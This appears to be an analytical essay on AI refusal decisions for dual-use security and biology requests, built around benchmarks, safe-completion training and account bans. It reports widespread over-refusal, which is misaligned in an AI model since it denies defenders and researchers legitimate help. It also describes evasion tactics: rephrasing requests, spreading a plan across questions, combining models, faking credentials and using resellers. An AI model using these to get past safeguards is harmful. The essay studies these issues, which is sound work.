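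Some current models refuse all requests of a certain type. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on security tasks, including requests for proofs of concept (programs that demonstrate a flaw) and for exploits. Five of the seven closed models refused every request of both types: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 had been the most willing of the Claude models compared in Anthropic's security tests, so the refusals may come partly from filters around the model.

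The argument from identical requests can't fully justify this, because the five models also refused the 157 proofs of concept that the benchmark rated lower-risk. Even if a model can't tell who is asking, it can often distinguish a minor flaw from a serious one, and H is smaller for a minor flaw. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused 6 of the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept and 35 of the 273 higher-risk ones. That difference of 9 percentage points was the largest for any model tested, so none of them adjusted its refusals much to the stakes.

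Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, criticise bans on whole topics for shutting out legitimate defenders. They propose judging a request by its technical substance instead of the user's stated intent. Their framework considers how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it. The contribution and the risk correspond to H in the calculation, the defensive benefit to B, and the expected frequency to 1 − π. The framework would let a developer refuse requests for the most dangerous exploits without refusing every request for an exploit.

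### Where the assumptions are weakest

H is the hardest quantity to estimate because it is an average, and for the most dangerous subjects rare catastrophes make up most of it. If one harmful answer in 10,000 contributed to a disaster causing a billion units of harm, H would be 100,000 even if the other 9,999 answers did no damage. A developer could observe thousands of harmful answers without seeing such a disaster, and the evidence on uplift so far is too limited to make up for the missing observations.

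The best threshold is sensitive to this uncertainty. With d = 3 and B = 1, the model should refuse 6.7% of harmless requests if H is 1,000, 23% if it is 10,000, 51% if it is 100,000 and 79% if it is a million. Two developers with equally good models and honest but different estimates of H could therefore release assistants with very different refusal rates. A developer who can't decide between estimates should average the estimates of H, rather than the refusal rates they imply. If H is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000, its average is 50,500 and the best refusal rate is 42%, because the higher figure accounts for almost all of the average.

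Developers rarely say what value of H they have in mind, but the formula can be used in reverse to find the value that a model's refusals imply. In the results of Gupta and Tanwisuth, the average threshold was 0.55 above the midpoint when the system prompt stressed answering and 0.30 above it when the prompt stressed refusing. If one request in 1,001 were harmful, those thresholds would be right for an H of roughly 260 and 500 times B, respectively. These figures are rough because they are based on averages over 13 models. Still, switching from the first prompt to the second roughly doubled the implied harm of an answer without making any answer more dangerous. Human judgement isn't a reliable guide either. Landy reports that when the stakes or base rates are lopsided, people move their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough.

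The share of harmful requests can also change. Someone who wants a working exploit has a reason to ask the model most likely to produce one, so a developer's best model may attract more attackers than its older ones. If harmful requests became ten times as common relative to harmless ones, the model with d = 3 and H = 1,000 should refuse 23% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%, the same change a tenfold rise in H would cause. Strict refusals might drive some attackers away, but they would also drive away legitimate users, and the share of harmful requests would fall only if a larger proportion of attackers left.

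Attackers can also reduce d by learning what a harmless request looks like. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* makes this point about a user who claims to be a nurse to get information about overdoses. Users learn from each other which claims work, so the model needs a rule that still works when users largely know it. A long chat history consistent with nursing is harder to fake than a single sentence, so it remains useful evidence for longer.

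The example's figures are also too optimistic because attackers can try more than once. In the second row of the table, the model answers 6.7% of harmful requests. If an attacker rephrased a request ten times and each version were scored independently, the chance of getting at least one answer would be about 50%. In practice the scores wouldn't be fully independent, since a model that recognises the underlying request is more likely to refuse every version. But the error rate per request can still greatly understate the chance that an attacker eventually gets an answer.

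The calculation also allows only a full answer or a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six kinds, including clarifying questions and limited safe help, but their signal detection analysis had to treat every reply except a refusal as the same response. The administrator may not need the whole exploit. A way to check whether her servers are vulnerable could provide much of B, with much less of H if an intruder received it, so it might be worth offering even when the full answer is not.

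## Whether a partial answer can be both useful and safe

A partial answer for the administrator might explain the flaw, list the affected versions, tell her how to check whether her servers run one of them, and point her to the patch, but leave out code for exploiting it. OpenAI calls this safe completion, which means answering as fully as a safety policy allows without giving detail that would enable harm. The company introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 to replace refusal training, in which a model learns either to comply fully or to refuse.

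### From the user's intent to the content of the answer

A refusal-trained model has to guess what the user intends, and a small change in wording can change the guess. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show this with two prompts about igniting a firework charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical figures, but the first reads like an engineering exercise and the second asks directly how to light the charge. OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the first prompt, but it explained what it was leaving out, recommended the relevant standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

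OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter post on the method, notes that someone with this question could be preparing a July 4 display, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that leaves out the dangerous figures doesn't have to work out which of these is true. This makes the method attractive for requests like the administrator's, where the model can't tell from the wording alone who sent it.

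OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or closely resembled one that did. Under the new version, the model must not provide "meaningful facilitation", which means help that materially lowers the barrier to a harmful act. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can now give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but nothing more specific. Yuan and colleagues think the old rule suited early models such as the first GPT-4, but that newer reasoning models can handle finer distinctions.

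If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. An attacker can avoid this refusal by not mentioning the plan, so most of the protection has to come from what the answer leaves out.

### How the training works

Safe completion starts like deliberative alignment, with supervised training on examples of reasoning that refers to the written safety policy. But these examples teach the model to choose among three kinds of response, instead of only complying or refusing. It answers directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, with high-level guidance and no operational detail. If it can't safely meet any part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

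Reinforcement learning follows, and this is where the method changes most. Two reward models score each final answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer scores 1 for safety if it fully complies with the policy, 0 if it severely or definitely violates it, and in between if it is borderline. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goals, for example with a clear explanation and a useful alternative.

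Here is how the reward might work for the administrator's request, with invented scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Instructions for checking and patching the servers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Exploit with one step missing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The partial answer gets a much higher reward than either the exploit or the bare refusal. Multiplying the scores matters because averaging them would give the working exploit 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55.

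The last row shows a weakness in multiplying the two scores. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplication lets the model give up a little safety for enough extra helpfulness. If a skilled attacker could easily supply the missing step, a score of 0.8 is too high, and training on it would teach the model to write nearly complete exploits. The method therefore depends on how accurately the safety grader judges what an answer makes possible, which gets harder as answers become more sophisticated.

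### Two comparisons with refusal training

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair similar to o4-mini, its small reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture, initial training data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The second pair was two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), which also differ in architecture, data and overall capability.

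Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They judged for themselves what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
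| o3 (refusal training) | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completion. GPT-5's share was half of o3's.

The controlled pair is good evidence that the training method itself can make a model more helpful without making it less safe. Automatic graders mostly agreed with the reviewers on a larger set of about 9,000 prompts. One exception was malicious prompts about illicit activity, on which the pair's safe-completion model was slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

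The unsafe answers also differed in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful requests, and their average harm, H in the previous section's calculation, was probably lower too. However, the grader rated only the text, and nobody tested whether the answers would have helped anyone in practice.

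On the same biology prompts, the two controlled models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completion scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5's lower rate of unsafe biology answers may therefore be due more to its other differences from o3 than to safe completion. The shift towards less severe failures is easier to attribute to safe completion because it appeared both between the controlled models and between o3 and GPT-5.

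### The same task with three purposes

OpenAI sorted real prompts by apparent intent, so its malicious prompts could also differ from its benign ones in subject or difficulty. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 115 sets of prompts that keep the task the same and change only the apparent purpose. In an invented example, a user might ask how to get past the password on a laptop because she runs the office IT desk, because she wants to read a colleague's messages, or without giving a reason. The version without a reason is the dual-use prompt. Each set also includes four rewordings of that prompt, for a total of 805 prompts.

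The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave every unsafe answer a zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these figures because a model can do little to help with them safely, but the average for dual-use prompts was only 0.48.

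Models lost most of these points by giving unsafe answers. When a model stayed safe on both the benign and dual-use versions of a task, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. This is encouraging for safe completion because it suggests that a restricted answer can keep most of its value, at least as measured by an automatic grader.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

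| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 21.6% | 52.1% |

High-level answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. An answer that leaves out the procedure can still reveal how something works, where it is weak or what strategy to use. Models did better when they changed the task. For example, a model could tell an administrator how to find and fix exposed servers instead of describing in general terms how an attacker gets in.

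The table doesn't prove that changing the task made those answers safer. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given direct answers to milder requests and high-level ones to more worrying requests. Tasks also differ in whether they have an obvious safer version. A fairer test would have each model answer every request in all three ways.

Rewording a prompt often changed whether the answer was safe. Models answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in 53.2% of cases and all five unsafely in 21.4%. In the other 25.4%, the answers were mixed. An attacker who tried every wording would have got at least one unsafe answer almost half the time.

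Some of these failures occurred even though the model could recognize that the request was risky. The researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often said that the prompt called for a restricted answer or a refusal, so better recognition of risky requests wouldn't fix those failures.

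These results rely heavily on two of the tested models. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and ranked first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and tied for second. Four students checked the prompt sets and found them mostly sound. They also rated one Llama model's answers to 120 prompts. On the dual-use prompts, Claude's harm scores averaged 0.71 points lower than the students' on a scale from 0 to 3, so the benchmark may undercount unsafe answers.

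### Whether stronger models do it better

Yuan and colleagues conclude that safe completion is especially well suited to stronger models like GPT-5. This is plausible, since a model has to know which details are dangerous and still write something useful without them. But neither of their comparisons isolates the effect of capability. The controlled comparison tests the method at only one level of capability, and the production models differ in almost everything else as well as capability. Testing whether safe completion helps stronger models more would take at least four models, a weaker and a stronger one each trained with and without safe completion.

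The human reviews offer little support for the claim. Safe completion led refusal training on helpfulness by 23 percentage points in the controlled pair and 24 in the production pair. Its lead on safety was larger for GPT-5 (five points compared with three), but GPT-5's other improvements could explain the difference.

Results on OpenSafeIntent also suggest that model size has a modest effect at most. The average score rose from 0.23 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.26 for the 32-billion one, and from 0.42 to 0.46 between OpenAI's 20-billion and 120-billion open-weight models. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.50, higher than Gemini 3 Flash at 0.45. Uppaal and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

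One test, *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), points the other way. It asked 18 models to describe pictures that contained the text of a harmful request. The ideal response would describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating it. GPT-5 did this 2.2% of the time, the smaller GPT-5 Mini 8.7% and the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, 12.9%. Qwen's models showed no steady trend with size. I wouldn't give this result much weight, because repeating a question about how to make a bomb does little to help anyone make one.

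### What a specialist loses

OpenAI's automatic helpfulness score counts only safe answers, which can make safe completion look better than it is for legitimate experts. Suppose four professional pyrotechnicians ask for firing figures. A refusal-trained model gives two of them full answers, which score 4 on the four-point scale, and refuses the other two, which scores 1. If the grader rates the full answers unsafe, they don't count and the model's helpfulness score is 1. A safe-completion model that gives all four a partial answer scoring 3 then leads by two points. If every answer counted, the refusal-trained model would average 2.5 and trail by half a point, and two of the four technicians would have been better off with the refusal-trained model.

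The human win rates avoid this problem because the reviewers compared answers whether or not they were safe. But OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record on general knowledge work, who may not know whether an answer would have been enough for a specialist.

How much a partial answer helps depends on what the user lacks. An administrator who only wants to know whether to patch her servers can get nearly everything she needs from one, but a penetration tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable still lacks the exploit. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks contained none of the figures the user asked for, and a technician who already had the manuals would gain almost nothing from it. The reply could still earn a 3 on OpenAI's scale, because concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal count as much as a partial answer.

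People prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants role-played people with benign or malicious motives and rated responses to their requests. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. The study measured how people felt about the responses, not whether they could have finished a task with them.

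The partial answers in that study were deliberately vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. This could be dangerous, because if the administrator mistook an incomplete check for a complete one, she might wrongly conclude that her servers were safe. GPT-5's fireworks reply avoided this problem by stating what it had left out.

A partial answer isn't necessarily a cautious one. Weidener and colleagues examined 540 partial answers to dual-use biology prompts, all from models that often answered partially, and found a safety-related reason for only 32.4%. The others may have been incomplete because the model didn't know more, so a test that counted every partial answer as a safe completion would overstate how careful these models are.

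### Uplift from a high-level answer

A strong model's general guidance might be good enough to help an attacker even without the details, but no published study seems to have measured how much it helps. The biology studies by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, and neither included a group limited to high-level answers. A direct test would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model that gives safe completions, and one with the same model unrestricted.

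Both studies contain hints that general guidance can be valuable. Hong's participants received objectives but no protocols, so they had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers point out that such early steps can stop people from starting, and more of the AI group got started. However, the models also gave detailed instructions, so the trial can't show which kind of help mattered. On Zhang's long virology task, the novices received the published paper describing the underlying method. The researchers think this probably reduced the uplift they measured, which suggests that models help partly by identifying what to read. A reference like that could easily pass as harmless background.

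General guidance may help trained attackers most, because they can fill in routine details themselves but may not know which approach to try. Withholding the details is a better defence against novices than against trained attackers.

The calculation from the previous section shows why this matters. Suppose a partial answer keeps a share b of the full answer's benefit B and a share g of its harm H. It beats both the full answer and a refusal when the odds that the request is harmful lie between

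(1 − b)B / ((1 − g)H) and bB / (gH)

With B = 1, H = 1,000, b = 0.6 and g = 0.05, the partial answer is best when the odds of a harmful request are between about 1 to 2,375 and 1 to 83. If there is one harmful request for every 1,000 harmless ones, the model should give the partial answer. If H rises to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the upper limit falls to about 1 to 8,300, and the model should refuse even the partial answer. If g rises above b, because attackers mainly need the general guidance, a partial answer is never the best choice.

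g can also be higher for a whole conversation than for any single answer. A user can ask a series of narrow questions and put the replies together, or take an outline from one model and get the details from another. Zhang's participants could use several models at once, and the researchers cite earlier work on how attackers might combine models to get around each one's safeguards. OpenAI's reward scores only the final response to each prompt, and OpenSafeIntent tests single questions, so neither would detect a harmful plan spread over many acceptable answers.

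## Whether a model can tell a researcher from an attacker

A model that gives a partial answer doesn't have to work out who is asking, but a penetration tester or vaccine researcher may need the part it leaves out. To give that part to these users and withhold it from attackers, the model has to tell the two groups apart. A model that is better at interpreting its input can do this only if the input contains some sign of the difference.

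A model can misjudge a user in three ways:

- It misreads the text. The request, or a file that comes with it, contains enough to settle the matter, and the model draws the wrong conclusion.
- It lacks context. Nothing in the conversation shows whether the administrator runs the servers she is asking about.
- It can't check a claim. She writes that the servers are hers, which an intruder could write just as easily.

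Greater capability should reduce misreading. It helps less with missing context, although a capable model may ask better questions or look through the files it can access. It helps almost not at all with false claims when the only evidence is what the user types.

### How well models read a biology request

The prompts in RefusalBench contain everything a model needs to sort them, because the label depends only on which protein the request names. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues put 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Six of the models show the main patterns:

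| Model | Refused: ordinary human protein | Refused: protein from a serious pathogen | Refused: toxin or controlled agent | J, toxins and controlled agents | J, openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
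| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between requests. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. GPT-5.5 refused work on ordinary human proteins more often than work on serious pathogens, which is hard to explain as a judgement about risk.

The last column uses the 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and it changes the ranking a good deal. Gemini refused 96% of those prompts but seldom refused research on toxins and controlled agents, mostly giving partial answers instead. That research can be legitimate, so Gemini's low score in the other J column may reflect a defensible policy. Even a high score wouldn't show that a model can tell a defence laboratory from a weapons programme, since requests from either would name the same toxin.

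Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about ordinary human proteins, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression because the model did not get better at detecting dual-use requests. It could not have done so on this test, because the earlier versions already refused every prompt about toxins and controlled agents. Opus 4.7 may have become better at catching disguised requests, which RefusalBench doesn't include, but that would not help the researchers whose ordinary requests it refused.

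*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) made requests harder to judge by hiding the danger in attached files. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 tasks with a concealed hazard and little research value, and adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies. In one hazardous task, the user makes an ordinary-sounding request for help producing a protein, but the attached sequence belongs to a toxin. One routine task names a cobra toxin and asks for small proteins that would bind to it, as someone developing an antivenom might. A careful reader would refuse the first request and help with the second.

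Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it open files and run tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than hazardous work, so its Youden's J was below zero. The team notes that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a strict developer might refuse some of them, but no sensible policy would refuse the antivenom more readily than the toxin. The evidence was in the files, so these were reading failures that a more capable system should be able to correct.

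### Filters that act before the model reads

In many of these cases, a filter blocked the request before it reached the model. Filters caused most of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it would also appear if some providers were stricter than others. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, because those tasks contain more alarming words ("pathogen", "immune evasion") but are less dangerous.

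The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when they were told to do the task. This suggests that models with room to reason can identify more real threats, but the gain was small, and the researchers call the result preliminary because the filters had blocked so many of the runs. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, so the question may have made it more suspicious in general without making it much better at spotting hazards.

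Weidener and colleagues reached a similar view of Anthropic's refusals. After adjusting for task type and risk level, they found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 77.6). They attribute this to the access path (everything between the user's request and the reply, including any filters) rather than to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The uniform reasons behind the refusals support this explanation, as does the small effect of changing the system prompt. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on a sample of 36 prompts, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points overall, while those of three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points.

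Refusals varied with both the protein and the task, so any filter was more than a simple list of forbidden words. For ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For proteins from serious pathogens, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and all requests for other kinds of task. A trained classifier could draw these distinctions, but so could the model itself, so it is plausible but not proven that the refusals came from the access path. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to report which component issued each refusal.

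Filters can also discriminate well. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 questions written by 15 specialists. The questions fall into three groups:

- 249 could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders.
- 149 concern legitimate research that somebody could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses.
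- 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most risky questions, 96.4% of the 398, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest, 5.6%. *BioTIER* counts a reply as a refusal if it offers only general background instead of what the user asked for, so these figures include some safe completions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. Its mistakes were concentrated in the subjects closest to the boundary between harmless and risky. In a later comparison, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model refused 64.6% of the risky questions, ranking second among 13 models.

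Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on July 2, a few weeks after the original tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones changed by at most about two points. Almost all of its refusals now came from Google's filter, which had produced none of them in May. Google had apparently made the system better at telling risky questions from harmless ones without releasing a more capable model. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. A published refusal rate can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

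Filters may look good in *BioTIER* and bad in BioSecBench-Refusal because the test materials differ. The harmless questions in *BioTIER* tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones, so a filter can separate many of them by style. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal use ordinary virology vocabulary, and the other tasks are dangerous because of their data, which a quick check of the wording would miss.

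### When the right answer depends on the person

Marshall and colleagues recommend refusing the 149 *BioTIER* questions about legitimate research when they come from the general public and answering them when they come from verified scientists. A model could understand every question perfectly and still not know whether to answer, because that depends on who is asking. The benchmark assumes that the user is a member of the public and counts every answer as an error, so a service for hospital virologists that scored 100% would refuse legitimate questions from its users.

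These questions make up more than a third of the risky ones, but that share reflects what the specialists chose to write. No public dataset shows how often people ask each kind of question in real traffic.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from real people in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so each time a model refused, it turned away a legitimate user. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models.

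The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, counting deflections and vague, generic advice as refusals. Claude had the highest rate (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). The rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading activity logs.

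Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% compared with 11.2%). The researchers sorted real requests by keyword, so the two groups may also differ in what people wanted, although the researchers describe them as equivalent in meaning. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained these words and that they account for roughly one refusal in eight, so the words can't explain most of the refusals.

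Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The refusals therefore seem to have depended more on the subject of a request than on single words. Refusing because of the subject is a subtler mistake than refusing to kill a Python process, but it still hurts defenders, because they work on the same subjects as attackers.

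Some of the refusals were plainly misreadings, since helping someone harden a system gives an attacker very little. Others are harder to call mistakes, because a defender who wants to remove malware and an attacker who wants to copy it might both ask how it survives a restart. The competition data contain no attackers' requests, so the study can't show whether the models' caution would have stopped any attackers. Newer models probably misread fewer requests, as Claude Haiku 5.5's results on security requests suggest, but those requests came with labels that real conversations lack.

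### Claims that anyone can type

The models refused more often when students explained who they were, with remarks such as "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for defenders. They refused 21.8% of the requests that contained such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. They refused 50.0% of the requests that contained both a statement of authority and attack words, though the published figures imply that there were only about ten such requests.

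The researchers then removed the statements from refused requests, which lowered the refusal rate for that group of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, but it is still weak because the change amounts to about 11 refusals. A model whose answers vary between attempts would have answered some of the refused requests on a second try even with the statements left in.

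Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. The statement may confirm that the request is sensitive, or it may resemble the false claims people use in jailbreaks. It would be reasonable for a model to ignore the statement if attackers make it as often as defenders do, and to treat it as a bad sign only if attackers make it more often. Nobody has published figures on whether they do.

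Having an application's developer vouch for the user didn't help on Anthropic's service either. In one alternative system prompt, Weidener and colleagues told the models that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work at a regulated institution. The two Anthropic models still refused every prompt in the sample about serious pathogens, toxins and controlled agents. This was frustrating for anyone who fit the description, but anybody with an account can write a system prompt, so the claim was hardly more reliable than one from the user.

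A model can ask for more detail, and sometimes this will be enough. If the administrator has forgotten to mention that she wants to test a patch, a question will bring that out, and the model can suggest a check that needs no exploit. But the model can't verify her reply any more than it could her original request. Questions that test her expertise would expose an impostor who knows little about the subject, but a skilled attacker would be able to answer them.

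The developer can find ways to check some claims. The administrator could prove that she controls her server by placing a particular file on it, as companies that issue website certificates already ask people to do. That would be much better evidence than her word, although it wouldn't stop her from using the exploit on someone else's server afterwards. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) argues for treating authorisation this way, as a signal from the surrounding system rather than as words in a prompt.

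### The accounts Anthropic closed

The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show how little a request may reveal about the user's intent. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says such users rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Instead, they get specialised help, a little at a time, with work that has more than one use.

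According to Business Standard, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a user's request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The application was for research that aimed to make chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can contribute to vaccines and treatments. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found that the work had links to a military research institute.

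That link came from an investigation of the account and the intermediary platform behind it. A more capable model could not have found it in the application, which suggested the opposite. Even the link did not establish what the research was for, since military institutes also develop vaccines.

Detection in the other cases relied on similar clues. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that the bird flu researcher had a random username, a private email service and a connection through a rented server. A grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, raised no alarm until Anthropic noticed that the account came from a reselling service.

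These clues are better evidence of evasion than of a plan to cause harm. Anthropic blocks access from certain countries, and all five cases involved attempts to get around those blocks. A scientist working on a vaccine in a blocked country would need the same kind of reseller and rented server as one working on a weapon. Some people also use private email because they value privacy.

Anthropic banned the accounts even though, according to CBS News, it could not establish that the scientists behind them meant harm. The expected-cost rule can justify such bans if the possible harm is large enough. But nobody has established whether these people were researchers or attackers, so nobody outside the company can say whether the bans were correct, and they can't serve as examples of a system telling the two apart.

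The bans didn't hold completely, either, as the operator of the intermediary platform later regained access under new identities. The platform could also switch to more permissive models, and *BioTIER* shows that these are easy to find. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, though the test did not check whether the answers were accurate.

Leong adds that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. In *BioTIER*, those two models refused 28.1% and 41.1% of the risky questions, while Anthropic's strongest models refused more than 90%. A suspicious user on one of the older models would therefore be refused less often but get less capable help.

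### What history and verified identity add

Account history gives a developer evidence that a single request can't. It is harder to fake than a typed claim, and it may reveal a project behind questions that look innocent one at a time. Some of this evidence, such as the email address and the source of the connection, is normally available to the developer but not to the model. A more capable model might help investigators read a long history, but only if the history exists. According to Tom's Hardware, after the ban in the chikungunya case, the same people kept trying to reach Claude through services that retain no data.

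Verified identity is useful because it is harder for attackers to obtain than for researchers. The odds that a user means harm change according to how much more common a piece of evidence is among harmful users than among legitimate ones. With invented figures:

| Evidence | Share of legitimate users who have it | Share of harmful users who have it | Odds of harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
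| Typed claim to be a researcher | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Verified place at a research institution | 60% | 1% | 0.017 |
| No verified place | 40% | 99% | 2.5 |

The typed claim barely changes the odds that a request is harmful, while verification cuts them by a factor of 60. Whether that is enough depends on how the harm compares with the benefit. Suppose one request is harmful for every 1,000 that are harmless. If a harmful answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, the odds must fall by a factor of 10 before answering is worthwhile, so verification is enough. If the ratio is 100,000, they must fall by a factor of 100, and verification is not enough. A check that is enough for one model may therefore not be enough for a more capable successor, unless the benefit of the answers has grown as fast as the harm.

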